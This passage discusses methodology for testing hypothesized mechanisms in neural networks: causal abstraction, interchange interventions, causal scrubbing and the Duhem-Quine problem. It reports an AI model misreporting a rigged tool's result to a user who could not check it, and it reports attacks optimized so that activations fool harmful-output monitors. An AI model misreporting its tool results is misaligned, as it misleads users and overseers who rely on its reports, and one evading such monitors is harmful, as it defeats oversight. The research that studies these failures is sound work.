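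Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that the amendment creates a new problem for Craver. If intervening on a whole can change its parts and intervening on the parts can change the whole, the amended theory makes them causes of each other, which most philosophers of mechanisms reject. They suggest adding a requirement that the effect come later than the cause. Claims about refusal meet this requirement, since a model computes its activations before it produces its answer.

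A further worry is that experiments can never show whether high-level variables have effects of their own, because any apparent effect of the judgment might be due to the activations alone. Gebharter (2024), in *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience*, considers the objection that grew out of this debate the most threatening one to causation by mental states. It matters less for someone testing a model, because the predicted result of every edit is the same whether or not the judgment counts as a cause in its own right. But a researcher who finds that both the judgment and the activations it consists of affect refusal has found only one cause.

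Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, define constitution by the impossibility of separating wholes from parts. According to their No De-Coupling theory, the constituents of a phenomenon are a set of its parts such that every known cause of the phenomenon also affects at least one member of the set, no member is superfluous, and the connection persists however many further causes researchers consider. Nobody can check every cause, so support for a claim of constitution builds up as attempts to break the connection fail.

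Interpretability researchers can test a claim that a set of activations makes up the judgment of harm by looking for a change to the prompt that alters the judgment but none of those activations. Finding one would show that the set is wrong or incomplete. The test requires some other way to detect the judgment, such as asking the model to rate the request.

The reply from Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, is the most helpful one for AI systems. They argue that the experimenter who taps the worm's head isn't intervening on its backing up as a whole. The tap is the input to a process, the backward movement is the output, and the neuron's activity comes in between. These are separate events, so ordinary causal experiments can connect them. A language model fits this description well, with the prompt as input and the answer as output:

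| Experiment | Worm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Start the process and record the part | Tap the head and record the neuron | Make a harmful request and read an activation |
| Start the process and block the part | Tap the head with the neuron disabled | Make a harmful request with the activation removed |
| Stimulate the part directly | Pass a current into the neuron | Steer the activation during a harmless request |

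Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the activity that experimenters produce in the part to be of the same kind as the activity that occurs naturally, and in an overlapping range. Brushing a worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but it doesn't follow that brushing the head kills neurons. Researchers can make the same mistake when a steering vector pushes activations far beyond anything a prompt produces.

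### What is left of the claim that both kinds of evidence test one mechanism

Baumgartner and Casini object that this reply turns the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causation, which Craver had set out to avoid. That may be a loss for the theory of explanation in neuroscience, but the claim about AI systems needs only ordinary causation. Researchers can change the prompt, edit the activations and record the output, and a single hypothesized mechanism can predict all the results.

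Another of their objections concerns a system in which an input affects a part only in one context, and the part affects the output only in two other contexts. Each of the three experiments succeeds if researchers run it in a suitable context, and the values of the part can match. Yet the input never affects the output through that part, because the two links never work at the same time. Similarly, one team could show that harmful requests change an activation in short chats, and another could show that the activation changes refusals in long ones. Together, these results could seem to support a mechanism that never operates. To avoid this, researchers should run the behavioral and internal tests under the same conditions, and check that the input still affects the output through the proposed part when they block other routes.

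Behavioral and internal experiments can test the same causal chain, but only if the conditions match and the researcher specifies which activations make up each high-level variable. Researchers cannot change a model's behavior without also changing something inside it.

### Multiple realizability and negative findings

A target can be red by being scarlet or maroon, and a model might judge a request harmful through many different patterns of activation. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Woodward points out that it is a weaker condition than conditional irrelevance. Multiple realizability requires only that some different low-level states realize the same high-level state, whereas conditional irrelevance requires that none of the differences between them affect the outcome.

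Multiple realizability makes it harder to show that a state is absent. Bailey and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. They optimized attacks to make the activations look harmless while the model still produced the harmful output. The monitors caught almost none of these attacks, which still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The same harmful behavior can therefore occur without the patterns the monitors had learned. Because the attacks were designed to evade the monitors, the result doesn't show how much those patterns vary in normal use.

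Backup routes also weaken negative findings. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, and Craver and colleagues use this example to explain why their experiments can show that something is part of a mechanism but not that it isn't. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in the language model Chinchilla 7B. When they removed a layer, later layers typically made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

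A negative finding should count for more when the test would detect more of the possible patterns. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is planning to deceive its users, and then a probe that never gives false alarms finds nothing. The probability falls to about 9 percent if the probe would detect such a plan 90 percent of the time, but only to about 41 percent if it would detect one 30 percent of the time.

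A positive finding doesn't require checking every pattern that could produce a behavior. If editing one pattern changes the model's behavior as predicted, it doesn't matter that others could have had the same effect. But when DeLeeuw and colleagues found that features labeled "deception" stayed mostly inactive while models lied, they had checked only some of the patterns that a plan to lie could consist of. Their result is evidence that those features don't represent the plan, but much weaker evidence that the models had no plan.

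## Causal abstraction: one test that takes in both kinds of evidence

In the nerve-agent example, the hypothesis was that two sets of activations that amount to the same judgment should lead to the same response. That prediction concerns only one high-level variable, but most hypothesized mechanisms have several, which affect one another as well as the output. Causal abstraction uses one equation to state the condition for all of these variables to match the network at once, and that equation covers both behavioral and internal tests.

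In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined what makes two causal models with different variables consistent descriptions of the same system. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed a stricter version, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of low-level variables. Scientists have used causal abstraction to study weather patterns, human brains, batteries and epidemics. Atticus Geiger and his co-authors began applying it to neural networks around 2020. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory that builds on Rubenstein's work. The method suits neural networks better than brains or weather because researchers can measure and change every activation exactly.

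### The equation

Let L be the detailed causal model, such as a neural network with a variable for every activation, and let H be the hypothesized mechanism. H is a causal abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the mapping covers. The symbols have these meanings:

- i is an intervention on the network, such as giving it a certain prompt or overwriting an activation. L_i is the network with that change in place.
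- Run(L_i) is the full list of values that the network's variables then take, from input to output.
- τ (tau) translates those values into values of H's variables. In the nerve-agent example, it would translate activations of 8 and 4 into *J* = 1, the judgment that a request is harmful.
- ω (omega) translates the intervention. Overwriting those activations with 3 and 4 would become the intervention that sets *J* to 0.
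- Run(H_ω(i)) is the list of values that H's variables take after the translated intervention.

The equation compares the results of two procedures. A researcher can change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first, make it in H and run H. If the two results ever differ, H is not a causal abstraction of L under that mapping.

Both τ and ω come from the mapping. In Beckers and Halpern's version, the researcher assigns a separate group of low-level variables to each variable of H and gives a rule for converting the group's values into that variable's value. The researcher may leave some activations out of every group, which amounts to claiming that H doesn't need to include them.

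### Behavioral tests as a special case

A behavioral test is this equation with i limited to interventions on the input and with only the output compared. Internal tests extend it to the variables in between, which a researcher can change, read or both:

| What the researcher changes | Compare the output | Compare an intermediate variable |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Behavioral test | Reading a state with a probe |
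| An internal state | Patching, ablation or steering | Following an edit's effects on later states |

Geiger and colleagues describe behavior as a causal model with only two variables, an input and an output that depends on it. This model is compatible with any mechanism connecting the two. They make this point about LIME, a popular method that explains a network's output by fitting a simpler model to its behavior on similar inputs. If two networks behave identically, LIME explains both the same way, however different they are inside.

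H has to satisfy the equation for every intervention the mapping covers, so a failure in any cell of the table counts against it. A mechanism that predicts the effects of a thousand activation edits still fails if it gets the response to an ordinary prompt wrong, as does one that predicts every response but gets the effect of one edit wrong. This requirement is the formal basis for treating behavioral and internal evidence as tests of one hypothesis. Treating them this way assumes that each experiment carried out the intended intervention, which the equation can't guarantee.

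### A network that implements a simple mechanism

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the equation with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

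If each object is a 0 or a 1, there are four inputs, *A*1 to *A*4, and 16 possible combinations. The obvious mechanism, M, has three steps:

- *B*1 = 1 if *A*1 equals *A*2, and 0 otherwise.
- *B*2 = 1 if *A*3 equals *A*4, and 0 otherwise.
- *C* = 1 ("yes") if *B*1 equals *B*2, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

A small neural network can implement M. Each of its units adds up its inputs with certain weights and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation written ReLU(*n*) = max(0, *n*). The first layer has four units:

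*h*1 = ReLU(*A*1 − *A*2), *h*2 = ReLU(*A*2 − *A*1), *h*3 = ReLU(*A*3 − *A*4), *h*4 = ReLU(*A*4 − *A*3)

When the first pair matches, *h*1 and *h*2 are both 0. When it doesn't, one of them is 1. So *p* = *h*1 + *h*2 is 1 if the first pair differs, and *q* = *h*3 + *h*4 is 1 if the second pair does. The second layer computes ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit combines these with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

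*Y* = ReLU(ReLU(*p* − *q*) + ReLU(*q* − *p*) − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*)

An output of zero means "yes", and anything above zero means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | Total before the last ReLU | *Y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |

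The network therefore behaves as M predicts on all 16 inputs. To test the steps in between, a researcher needs to map M's variables to parts of the network. Here *B*1 corresponds to *h*1 and *h*2, with *B*1 = 1 when the two are equal, and *B*2 corresponds to *h*3 and *h*4 in the same way. No variable of M corresponds to the second layer.

Suppose the researcher runs the network on (1, 1, 1, 0). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". The researcher then repeats the run, but replaces *h*1 and *h*2 with their values on another input, (1, 0, 0, 0), whose first pair differs. This is an interchange intervention. It changes *h*1 from 0 to 1, so *p* and *q* are now both 1 and the network answers "yes". M predicts the same change, because setting *B*1 to 0 makes it equal to *B*2. Every other such swap also turns out as M predicts, so M is a causal abstraction of the network.

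The mapping covers only values that some input produces. If the researcher set both *h*1 and *h*2 to 5, the two would be equal, but *p* would be 10 and the network would treat the pair as different. Edits that push a network into unnatural states can therefore make a correct mechanism look wrong.

Networks that learn this task through training usually spread a variable across many overlapping units. In earlier work that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, researchers trained such a network and could not match M's variables to groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the activations, which means describing the same activations along different axes. Similarly, the same position on a map can be given in miles north and east or in miles along two diagonal roads.

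### Two circuits with the same behavior

Now consider a second circuit from the same paper, M\*:

- *D*1 = 1 if *A*1 equals *A*2, and 0 otherwise.
- *D*2 = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 otherwise.
- *C* = *D*2.

M\* works out the whole answer in *D*2 and copies it to the output. *D*1 affects nothing.

M and M\* give the same answer on all 16 inputs, so no behavioral test can distinguish them. Reading *D*1 would not help either, because it has the same value as *B*1 on every input. A probe on *D*1 for whether the first pair matches would be right every time.

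Suppose a system works like M\*, but a researcher hypothesizes M and maps *B*1 to *D*1. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0) both pairs match, and the system answers "yes". The researcher then replaces *D*1 with its value on (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0. According to M, *B*1 now differs from *B*2, so the answer should change to "no". The system still answers "yes", because its output depends only on *D*2.

There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to choose an input to run and an input to copy from. Swapping *D*1 never changes the system's answer, so M is right only when it predicts no change. It predicts no change when the first pair matches in both inputs or in neither. The first pair matches in 8 of the 16 inputs, so M is right in 8 × 8 + 8 × 8 = 128 cases, or 50 percent.

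That 50 percent overstates how well M does. All 128 of its correct predictions are that the swap will not change the answer. In 16 of those cases, the two inputs are the same, so the swap changes nothing and the test is purely behavioral. In the other 128 of the 256 cases, M wrongly predicts that the answer will change.

So M fits the behavior but fails the internal test under that mapping. Mapping *B*2 to *D*2 would not help, because swapping *D*2 also gives the predicted answer in only 128 cases. M can pass the test under a more elaborate mapping that reads *B*2 from *D*1 and *D*2 together.

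The internal test settles the question here because M and M\* differ only internally. If the researcher had instead hypothesized that the system only checks whether the first pair matches, the single input (1, 1, 0, 1) would have refuted that hypothesis, because it predicts "yes" and the system outputs "no".

As with the parts of speech in BERT, a successful probe of *D*1 doesn't show that the system uses the information the probe detects. Geiger, Harding and Icard would not say that *D*1 represents whether the first pair matches, because they require the system to use that information and the state to be capable of misrepresenting it.

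### Scoring a partial match

The 50 percent is M's interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions whose outcome the hypothesized mechanism predicts correctly. Each swap i scores 1 if L_i and H_ω(i) give the same output and 0 if they don't, and the accuracy is the average score over a chosen distribution of swaps. When each input is swapped only with itself, this reduces to ordinary accuracy at predicting behavior.

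One advantage of swaps is that researchers only have to say which activations hold a variable, not how those activations encode it. If the network has activation *a* on some input, and H's variable has the value *b* on that input, then *a* stands for *b*. This fails if two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the variable, but in that case H can't be an abstraction under that mapping anyway.

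The score also depends on which swaps the researcher tries. If 95 percent of the test inputs had a matching first pair, two randomly chosen inputs would usually have the same value of *B*1, and the same wrong hypothesis about M\* would score 90.5 percent. A high score therefore means little unless the mechanism predicts a change for many of the swaps.

Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure of approximate abstraction, which measures how far apart the two sides of the equation are instead of requiring them to be equal. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure the difference between two results, how often to try each intervention, and whether to report an average or another summary, such as the worst case. For a safety claim, the worst case may matter more than the average, because a mechanism could predict the results of nearly every swap and still fail on the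 few inputs that lead to harmful behavior.

A near miss can also leave it unclear which mechanism to attribute to the network. Suppose a network follows M except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly speaking, it implements a more complicated mechanism that includes this exception. But Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that M could still be the better explanation, partly because it is simpler. M also lets us say that the network made a mistake about that pair, whereas under the more complicated mechanism the wrong answer would be normal operation.

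These tests can use steering instead of swapping, but success is then weaker evidence because a steering vector may change something that has the same value on every real input, as Geiger and colleagues point out.

### Causal scrubbing and step-by-step checks

A perfect interchange intervention accuracy doesn't prove that H is a causal abstraction, because the score compares only outputs. In a comparison of several such tests on the Alignment Forum, Erik Jenner and co-authors (2023) give the extreme case of a network whose output never changes. Any mechanism that always outputs that constant would score 100 percent, whatever its intermediate steps.

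Swapping one variable at a time can also hide errors. If a network computes something three times and uses the majority result, changing one copy never alters the outcome. A proposed mechanism in which each copy is irrelevant would pass until someone changed two copies together. Jenner and co-authors found that this kind of problem can arise with as few as five variables, and consider simultaneous swaps necessary.

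Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research developed, instead makes only changes that should not matter if the hypothesis is right. For example, *h*1 = 1, *h*2 = 0 and *h*1 = 0, *h*2 = 1 both mean that the first pair differs, so replacing one with the other should not change the answer. The earlier test that replaced activations of 8 and 4 with 3 and 9 used the same reasoning. Causal scrubbing applies it to the whole network, working back from the output to the inputs. If a part of the network is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement can come from any input. The researcher then compares the average output before and after the replacements.

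Causal scrubbing never checks whether the changes that should matter do matter. An extreme example is the hypothesis that every part of the network matters and stores all the information it receives. It allows no replacements, so causal scrubbing always accepts it, while interchange interventions would expose it. Comparing averages can also hide errors. If scrubbing turned every answer in the same-or-different task into a coin flip, the average answer would still be half "yes" and half "no". Researchers usually scrub the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, which would reveal the problem because half the answers would now be wrong.

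Causal scrubbing is stricter in one respect. If an early activation affects the output by several paths, the method makes a separate copy of it for each path, so it can combine information from more inputs than an ordinary swap can. This copying can make the computing time grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Jenner's own proposal, locally consistent abstraction, checks each step of a mechanism separately. The researcher translates the network's values just before a step, applies H's rule for that step, and compares the result with the translation of what the network computed. This can catch an invented intermediate step that has no effect on the output. But if a network performs the same computation twice and averages the results, a mechanism that includes only one of the copies can pass, because each step it describes is accurate. Interchange interventions can reject it,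 because changing one copy has less effect than the mechanism predicts.

Whether that mechanism is good enough depends on what it will be used for. It would predict the network's ordinary behavior well, but someone who wanted to switch the computation off would need to know about both copies. For reasons like this, Jenner and co-authors don't assume that the strictest test is always the best.

Small errors can also affect one score much more than another. Their example is a network that uses 64-bit numbers to simulate a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and a hypothesis that describes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local errors are small. Over a long simulation they build up until the final positions no longer match, and interchange intervention accuracy would count the hypothesis as a failure. Two teams using different scores could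 therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same hypothesis, even if all their measurements were correct.

### Checking the scores themselves

A real network has too many possible swaps to try them all, so researchers measure accuracy on a sample. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides error bounds for such measurements. If the researcher fixes the number of random swaps, *n*, in advance, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true score is within

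√(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of the measured one. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, this requires 738 swaps.

The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. The paper also gives bounds that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest are wide, but a version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in the paper's experiments.

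These experiments also show how much the choice of swaps matters. One of them tested whether a network that recognizes handwritten digits could be represented by a smaller network that kept only the 256 units, out of 512 in one layer, whose activations varied most. The two networks agreed 99.0 percent of the time when each of these units had a 10 percent chance of taking its value from another image, but only 68.9 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. More samples would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which kind of swap is the right test.

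Error bounds also can't show whether a score detects the errors it should. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, using systems whose correct high-level description was already known, including a simulated gas, a predator-prey model and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. These systems serve as positive controls. The researchers tested more than thirty scores on correct and deliberately broken descriptions, then on six small systems designed to expose particular mistakes.

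No score based only on behavior, or only on reading internal states, consistently detected the six mistakes. This is partly because Méloux and colleagues chose mistakes that ordinary observation would miss. More surprisingly, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six.

One false hypothesis that it caught closely resembles the error about M\*. In the simulated system, an input *x* separately determines an intermediate variable, *m* = 2*x* + 1, and the output, *y* = 3*x* + 2. The false hypothesis is that *m* determines the output by the rule *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5. This rule gives the right output for every *x* unless someone changes *m* directly.

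In one case that the score missed, the system computes *m* = 2*x* and then adds 3, but the hypothesis says that *m* = 3*x* and that the output is two-thirds of *m* plus 3. Both give 2*x* + 3. A swap copies 2*x* in the system and 3*x* in the hypothesis, so the outputs still match even though the hypothesis is wrong about *m*. The score also missed a backup route through two variables that the hypothesis left out. The route has no effect while those variables are equal, and interchange interventions on the mapped variables never disturb them.

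The exact count of two may reflect how Méloux and colleagues implemented the score. In one mistake that the score reportedly missed, the output depends on *m*, but according to the hypothesis it depends only on *x*. By the standard definition, swapping *m* should expose this. One mistake it reportedly caught concerns values of *m* that no input produces, which ordinary swaps should not reach. The failures to detect the wrong value of *m* and the backup route, however, follow from the definition itself.

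Their replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It measures the average difference between the two sides of the equation, and it can include intermediate variables as well as the output. It also sometimes adds random noise to parts of the system that the hypothesis leaves out, to check whether they matter. Without the noise, it missed the backup route and one other hidden influence.

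About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the broken descriptions. Rarer errors take proportionally more interventions to find. If a hypothesis fails on 1 percent of interventions, a researcher needs roughly 300 random ones for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. This number does not depend on the size of the network, which is encouraging for work on large models, although each intervention on a large model takes more compute.

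It is less clear how well the new score would work on a language model. The main benchmark included only one transformer (the type of network behind current language models), which a compiler had built from a known program. The same team also designed both the score and the tests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that, because the Causal Abstraction Error takes the mapping as given, a sufficiently contrived mapping could let a wrong mechanism pass.

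## What a disagreement refutes, and how to find the faulty assumption

When a network does not behave as a hypothesized mechanism predicts, the hypothesis may be wrong or the experiment may be flawed. A researcher whose behavioral and internal evidence disagree has to work out which.

### The argument

The case for treating both kinds of evidence as tests of one hypothesis combines ideas that different people developed separately. Woodward's definition of an intervention covers changes to inputs and to activations. The abstraction equation of Geiger and colleagues requires one mechanism to predict the effects of both. A third idea, about what a failed prediction proves, comes from the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In a comparison of interpretability with neuroscience, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, write that the field still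 lacks a general logic for getting from results to claims about mechanisms. Together, the three ideas give the following argument:

1. A hypothesized mechanism implies how a model's output would change if someone changed its input or its internal states.
2. To predict the result of an actual experiment, a researcher has to combine the mechanism with auxiliary assumptions about the experiment.
3. The mechanism and the assumptions behind a behavioral test predict one result. The mechanism and the assumptions behind an internal test predict another.
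4. The behavioral prediction succeeds and the internal prediction fails.
5. So the mechanism and the assumptions behind the internal test cannot all be true.
6. Nothing so far shows whether the false claim is the mechanism or one of those assumptions.

The same reasoning applies if the behavioral prediction is the one that fails.

Someone who sides with the behavioral evidence in this situation keeps the mechanism and must reject an assumption behind the internal test, while someone who sides with the internal evidence keeps those assumptions and must reject the mechanism. Either could be right in a particular case. Following a general rule that favors one source would mean choosing a side without checking the assumptions.

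Researchers often have many assumptions to check. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists some for each common method. Activation patching assumes that the patch does not switch on a dormant circuit. Work with sparse autoencoders assumes that the features are the model's own, not one of many ways to divide up its activations. Ablating what a probe reads assumes that the ablation removes all the information. Behavioral tests also rest on assumptions, for example that two prompts differ only in the intended respect and that the grader scored the answers correctly.

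Researchers seldom list these assumptions in one place. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on their assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so their sample doesn't show how common the omission is.

### Duhem's problem

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argued that a failed prediction counts against a group of hypotheses, never against one alone. In one of his examples, Franz Neumann had assumed that polarized light vibrates in a certain direction. Otto Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, a particular arrangement of light beams should produce bright and dark bands on a photographic plate. No bands appeared, which seemed to refute Neumann.

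But Wiener had also assumed that the light intensity the plate recorded depended on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis could survive if intensity depended on potential energy instead. Similarly, when a researcher's probe detects no sign of a state, the state may be absent, or the probe may respond to something else.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem. In its general form, a hypothesis *H* yields a prediction *P* only with the help of auxiliary assumptions:

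*H* and *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ together imply *P*.

If *P* is false, at least one item on the left is false. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* applies this to a criminal case in which an expert rejected chance as the explanation because the result was improbable. The calculation also relied on other, unverified assumptions, so the improbable result might only have shown that one of those was wrong.

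Sometimes it is right to blame an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's theory. Astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit was also slightly off, and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun, but it did not exist. The discrepancy remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity. The astronomers could not have worked out in advance, by logic alone, which orbit required a new planet and which required a new theory.

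Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking him apart, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. Interpretability researchers can often work more like watchmakers. They can test a probe on a model they trained to have a known goal before using it on a model whose goals they don't know.

Physicists can also do this to some extent. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018) describes how researchers at the Large Hadron Collider handled Duhem's problem when they discovered the Higgs boson. They tested each auxiliary assumption under several conditions. Some of these tests took place before the collider existed, and others relied on the overlap between its experiments.

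Psychologists faced this problem when measuring traits that can't be observed directly, such as anxiety. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a test has this validity to the extent that predictions based on the test and a theory of the trait succeed. They pointed out that a prediction can fail because the test doesn't measure the trait, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. A probe meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested also needs support from successful predictions.

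### Dividing the blame

A researcher can estimate how likely each claim is to be false, even though they can't deduce which one is. The following example uses invented numbers.

- Before any test, the hypothesized mechanism has a probability of 0.6.
- The behavioral test is sound, meaning that its assumptions hold, with probability 0.9. The internal test is sound with probability 0.7.
- An unsound test is a coin toss, so it gives the predicted result half the time regardless of whether the hypothesis is true.
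- If the hypothesis is true, a sound test always gives the predicted result.
- If the hypothesis is false, a sound behavioral test still gives the predicted result with probability 0.5, because many other mechanisms would produce the same behavior. A sound internal test does so with probability 0.1.

Suppose that the behavioral prediction succeeds and the internal prediction fails, and that the soundness of each test is independent of the other and of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of these two results is

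(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) × (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425.

If it is false, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39.

Bayes' theorem then gives the new probability of the hypothesis:

(0.6 × 0.1425) / (0.6 × 0.1425 + 0.4 × 0.39) ≈ 0.35.

The behavioral success alone would have raised it from 0.6 to 0.74, so the internal failure more than cancels that gain. But the failure also makes the internal test look worse. The probability that it is unsound rises from 0.30 to 0.48. There are three ways to account for the results:

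| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is false and the internal test is sound | 0.52 |
| The hypothesis is true and the internal test is unsound | 0.35 |
| The hypothesis is false and the internal test is unsound | 0.12 |

A researcher who had checked the internal test beforehand could draw a firmer conclusion. Suppose a sound test always passes a positive control (a trial on a case with a known answer) and an unsound one passes half the time. Three passes in a row would raise the probability that the test is sound from 0.7 to about 0.95. The same disagreement would then reduce the probability of the hypothesis to 0.07.

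| Probability that the internal test is sound, before the disagreement | Probability of the hypothesis afterwards | Probability that the internal test is unsound afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

When a test is probably unsound, the disagreement barely changes how probable the hypothesis is. The slogan "refute the hypothesis, not the data" therefore holds only to the extent that researchers have checked the tests.

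The example makes positive controls look more powerful than they often are. A probe might pass three controls on small models and fail on a large one for a reason the controls could not reveal. Three passes on very similar cases should also raise confidence less than three passes on different ones.

### A procedure for finding the fault

A researcher faced with a disagreement can go through six steps:

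1. Check that both results answer the same question.
2. Check that both tests used the same inputs, the same version of the model and the same settings.
3. Check that both results describe the mechanism at the same level.
4. Run positive controls for both tests.
5. If both tests pass, revise the hypothesis so that it explains both results.
6. Use the revised hypothesis to make a new prediction that could fail, and test it.

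The three comparisons are worth making first because they take little work and may show that there is no disagreement. For example, *What Would Falsify It?* measures the effect of an internal edit both by next-token probabilities and by the text the model writes. If the model always writes the most likely token, an edit can shift the probabilities without changing the text. One team could then correctly report an effect on the probabilities while another correctly reports no effect on the text.

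Differences in the level of analysis can be just as misleading. Hu and colleagues describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which neuroscientists could still tell what task an animal was doing after excluding every neuron that individually responded to the task. A team studying only single neurons could have missed information that a team studying the whole population would find. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis in its own right.

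Positive controls matter most when a test finds nothing, but a control that doesn't clearly work can also weaken an apparent success. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined why a Llama model answered differently when prompts expressed skepticism about science. Copying one layer's activations from a neutral prompt into the run on a skeptical one restored the neutral behavior in 83 percent of the cases where the two prompts had led to different behavior. The paper describes this result only as consistent with the layer causing the difference, because the effect was not statistically significant and a positive control did not clearly work.

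A test can also succeed for the wrong reason, and detecting this requires a different kind of control. *What Would Falsify It?* took multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer. This made models far more likely to choose that answer, and the experiment tested whether their later explanations drew on the expert's opinion. In one model, edits along a direction that encoded the opinion had a larger effect than edits along a random direction with similar geometry, which would normally count as a success. But a direction derived by the same procedure from scrambled labels had 61 to 76 percent of the effect, even though it carried no information about what the expert had said.

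Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of removing a component with the effect of removing random components of the same size. The result with scrambled labels suggests that this random baseline is sometimes too easy to beat. A better control is to repeat the whole procedure with only the information of interest removed.

Even a well-tested method can rest on a false assumption in a new setting. When neuroscientists temporarily silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds immediately sing worse. When they permanently destroy the region, the birds also sing worse at first, but their singing later recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts other regions downstream, so it was a mistake to assume that silencing a region reveals only what that region contributes.

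If both tests hold up, the hypothesis has to change. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, mice have to wait before making a movement. Neurons on both sides of a motor area are active during the wait, and their activity predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. Each side might have recovered by itself, or the other side might have restored it. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers silenced both sides at once. The activity had not recovered by the end of the wait, which suggests that an undisturbed side can restore the other.

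### The misreported tool result

In one real case, a rigged tool returned 492 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was instructed to report results accurately, but was also told that the user could not see the tool's output. The model therefore had an opportunity to mislead a user who could not check.

The mistake was part of a pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that when the model received a wrong or surprising result from a tool, it typically claimed that the tool had returned the expected one.

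The internal evidence first seemed to support the suspicion that the model was misreporting the tool's result on purpose, because researchers found active features related to bugs and deception. They then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, and found two competing influences on the answer. A feature for "ends in 92" came from the tool's result, and a feature for "ends in 91" came from an answer the model had computed while reading the question. The precomputed answer had more influence.

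So the apparent conflict was partly between two pieces of internal evidence, and a rule favoring internal evidence would not have settled it.

The most useful step here is to separate whether the model said something false from why it did. The transcript shows that the model made a false statement about the tool, but it can't show whether an intention to deceive caused that statement. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deception even though neither coin has anything to do with misleading anyone.

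If an intention to deceive had caused the report, signs of it should have appeared before the model answered, but the deception features Anthropic describes became active on tokens after the answer. When researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" This is further evidence that the model had registered the discrepancy.

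Opus 4.6 may have reported the answer it had already computed and then registered the conflict with the tool's result. This hypothesis explains all of the evidence above and fits it better than planned deception does, but it remains tentative. The attribution graph covers only one of the episodes in which the behavior occurred. The features might also have missed an earlier intention, just as features labeled "deception" stayed mostly inactive when models lied in the game of hidden roles.

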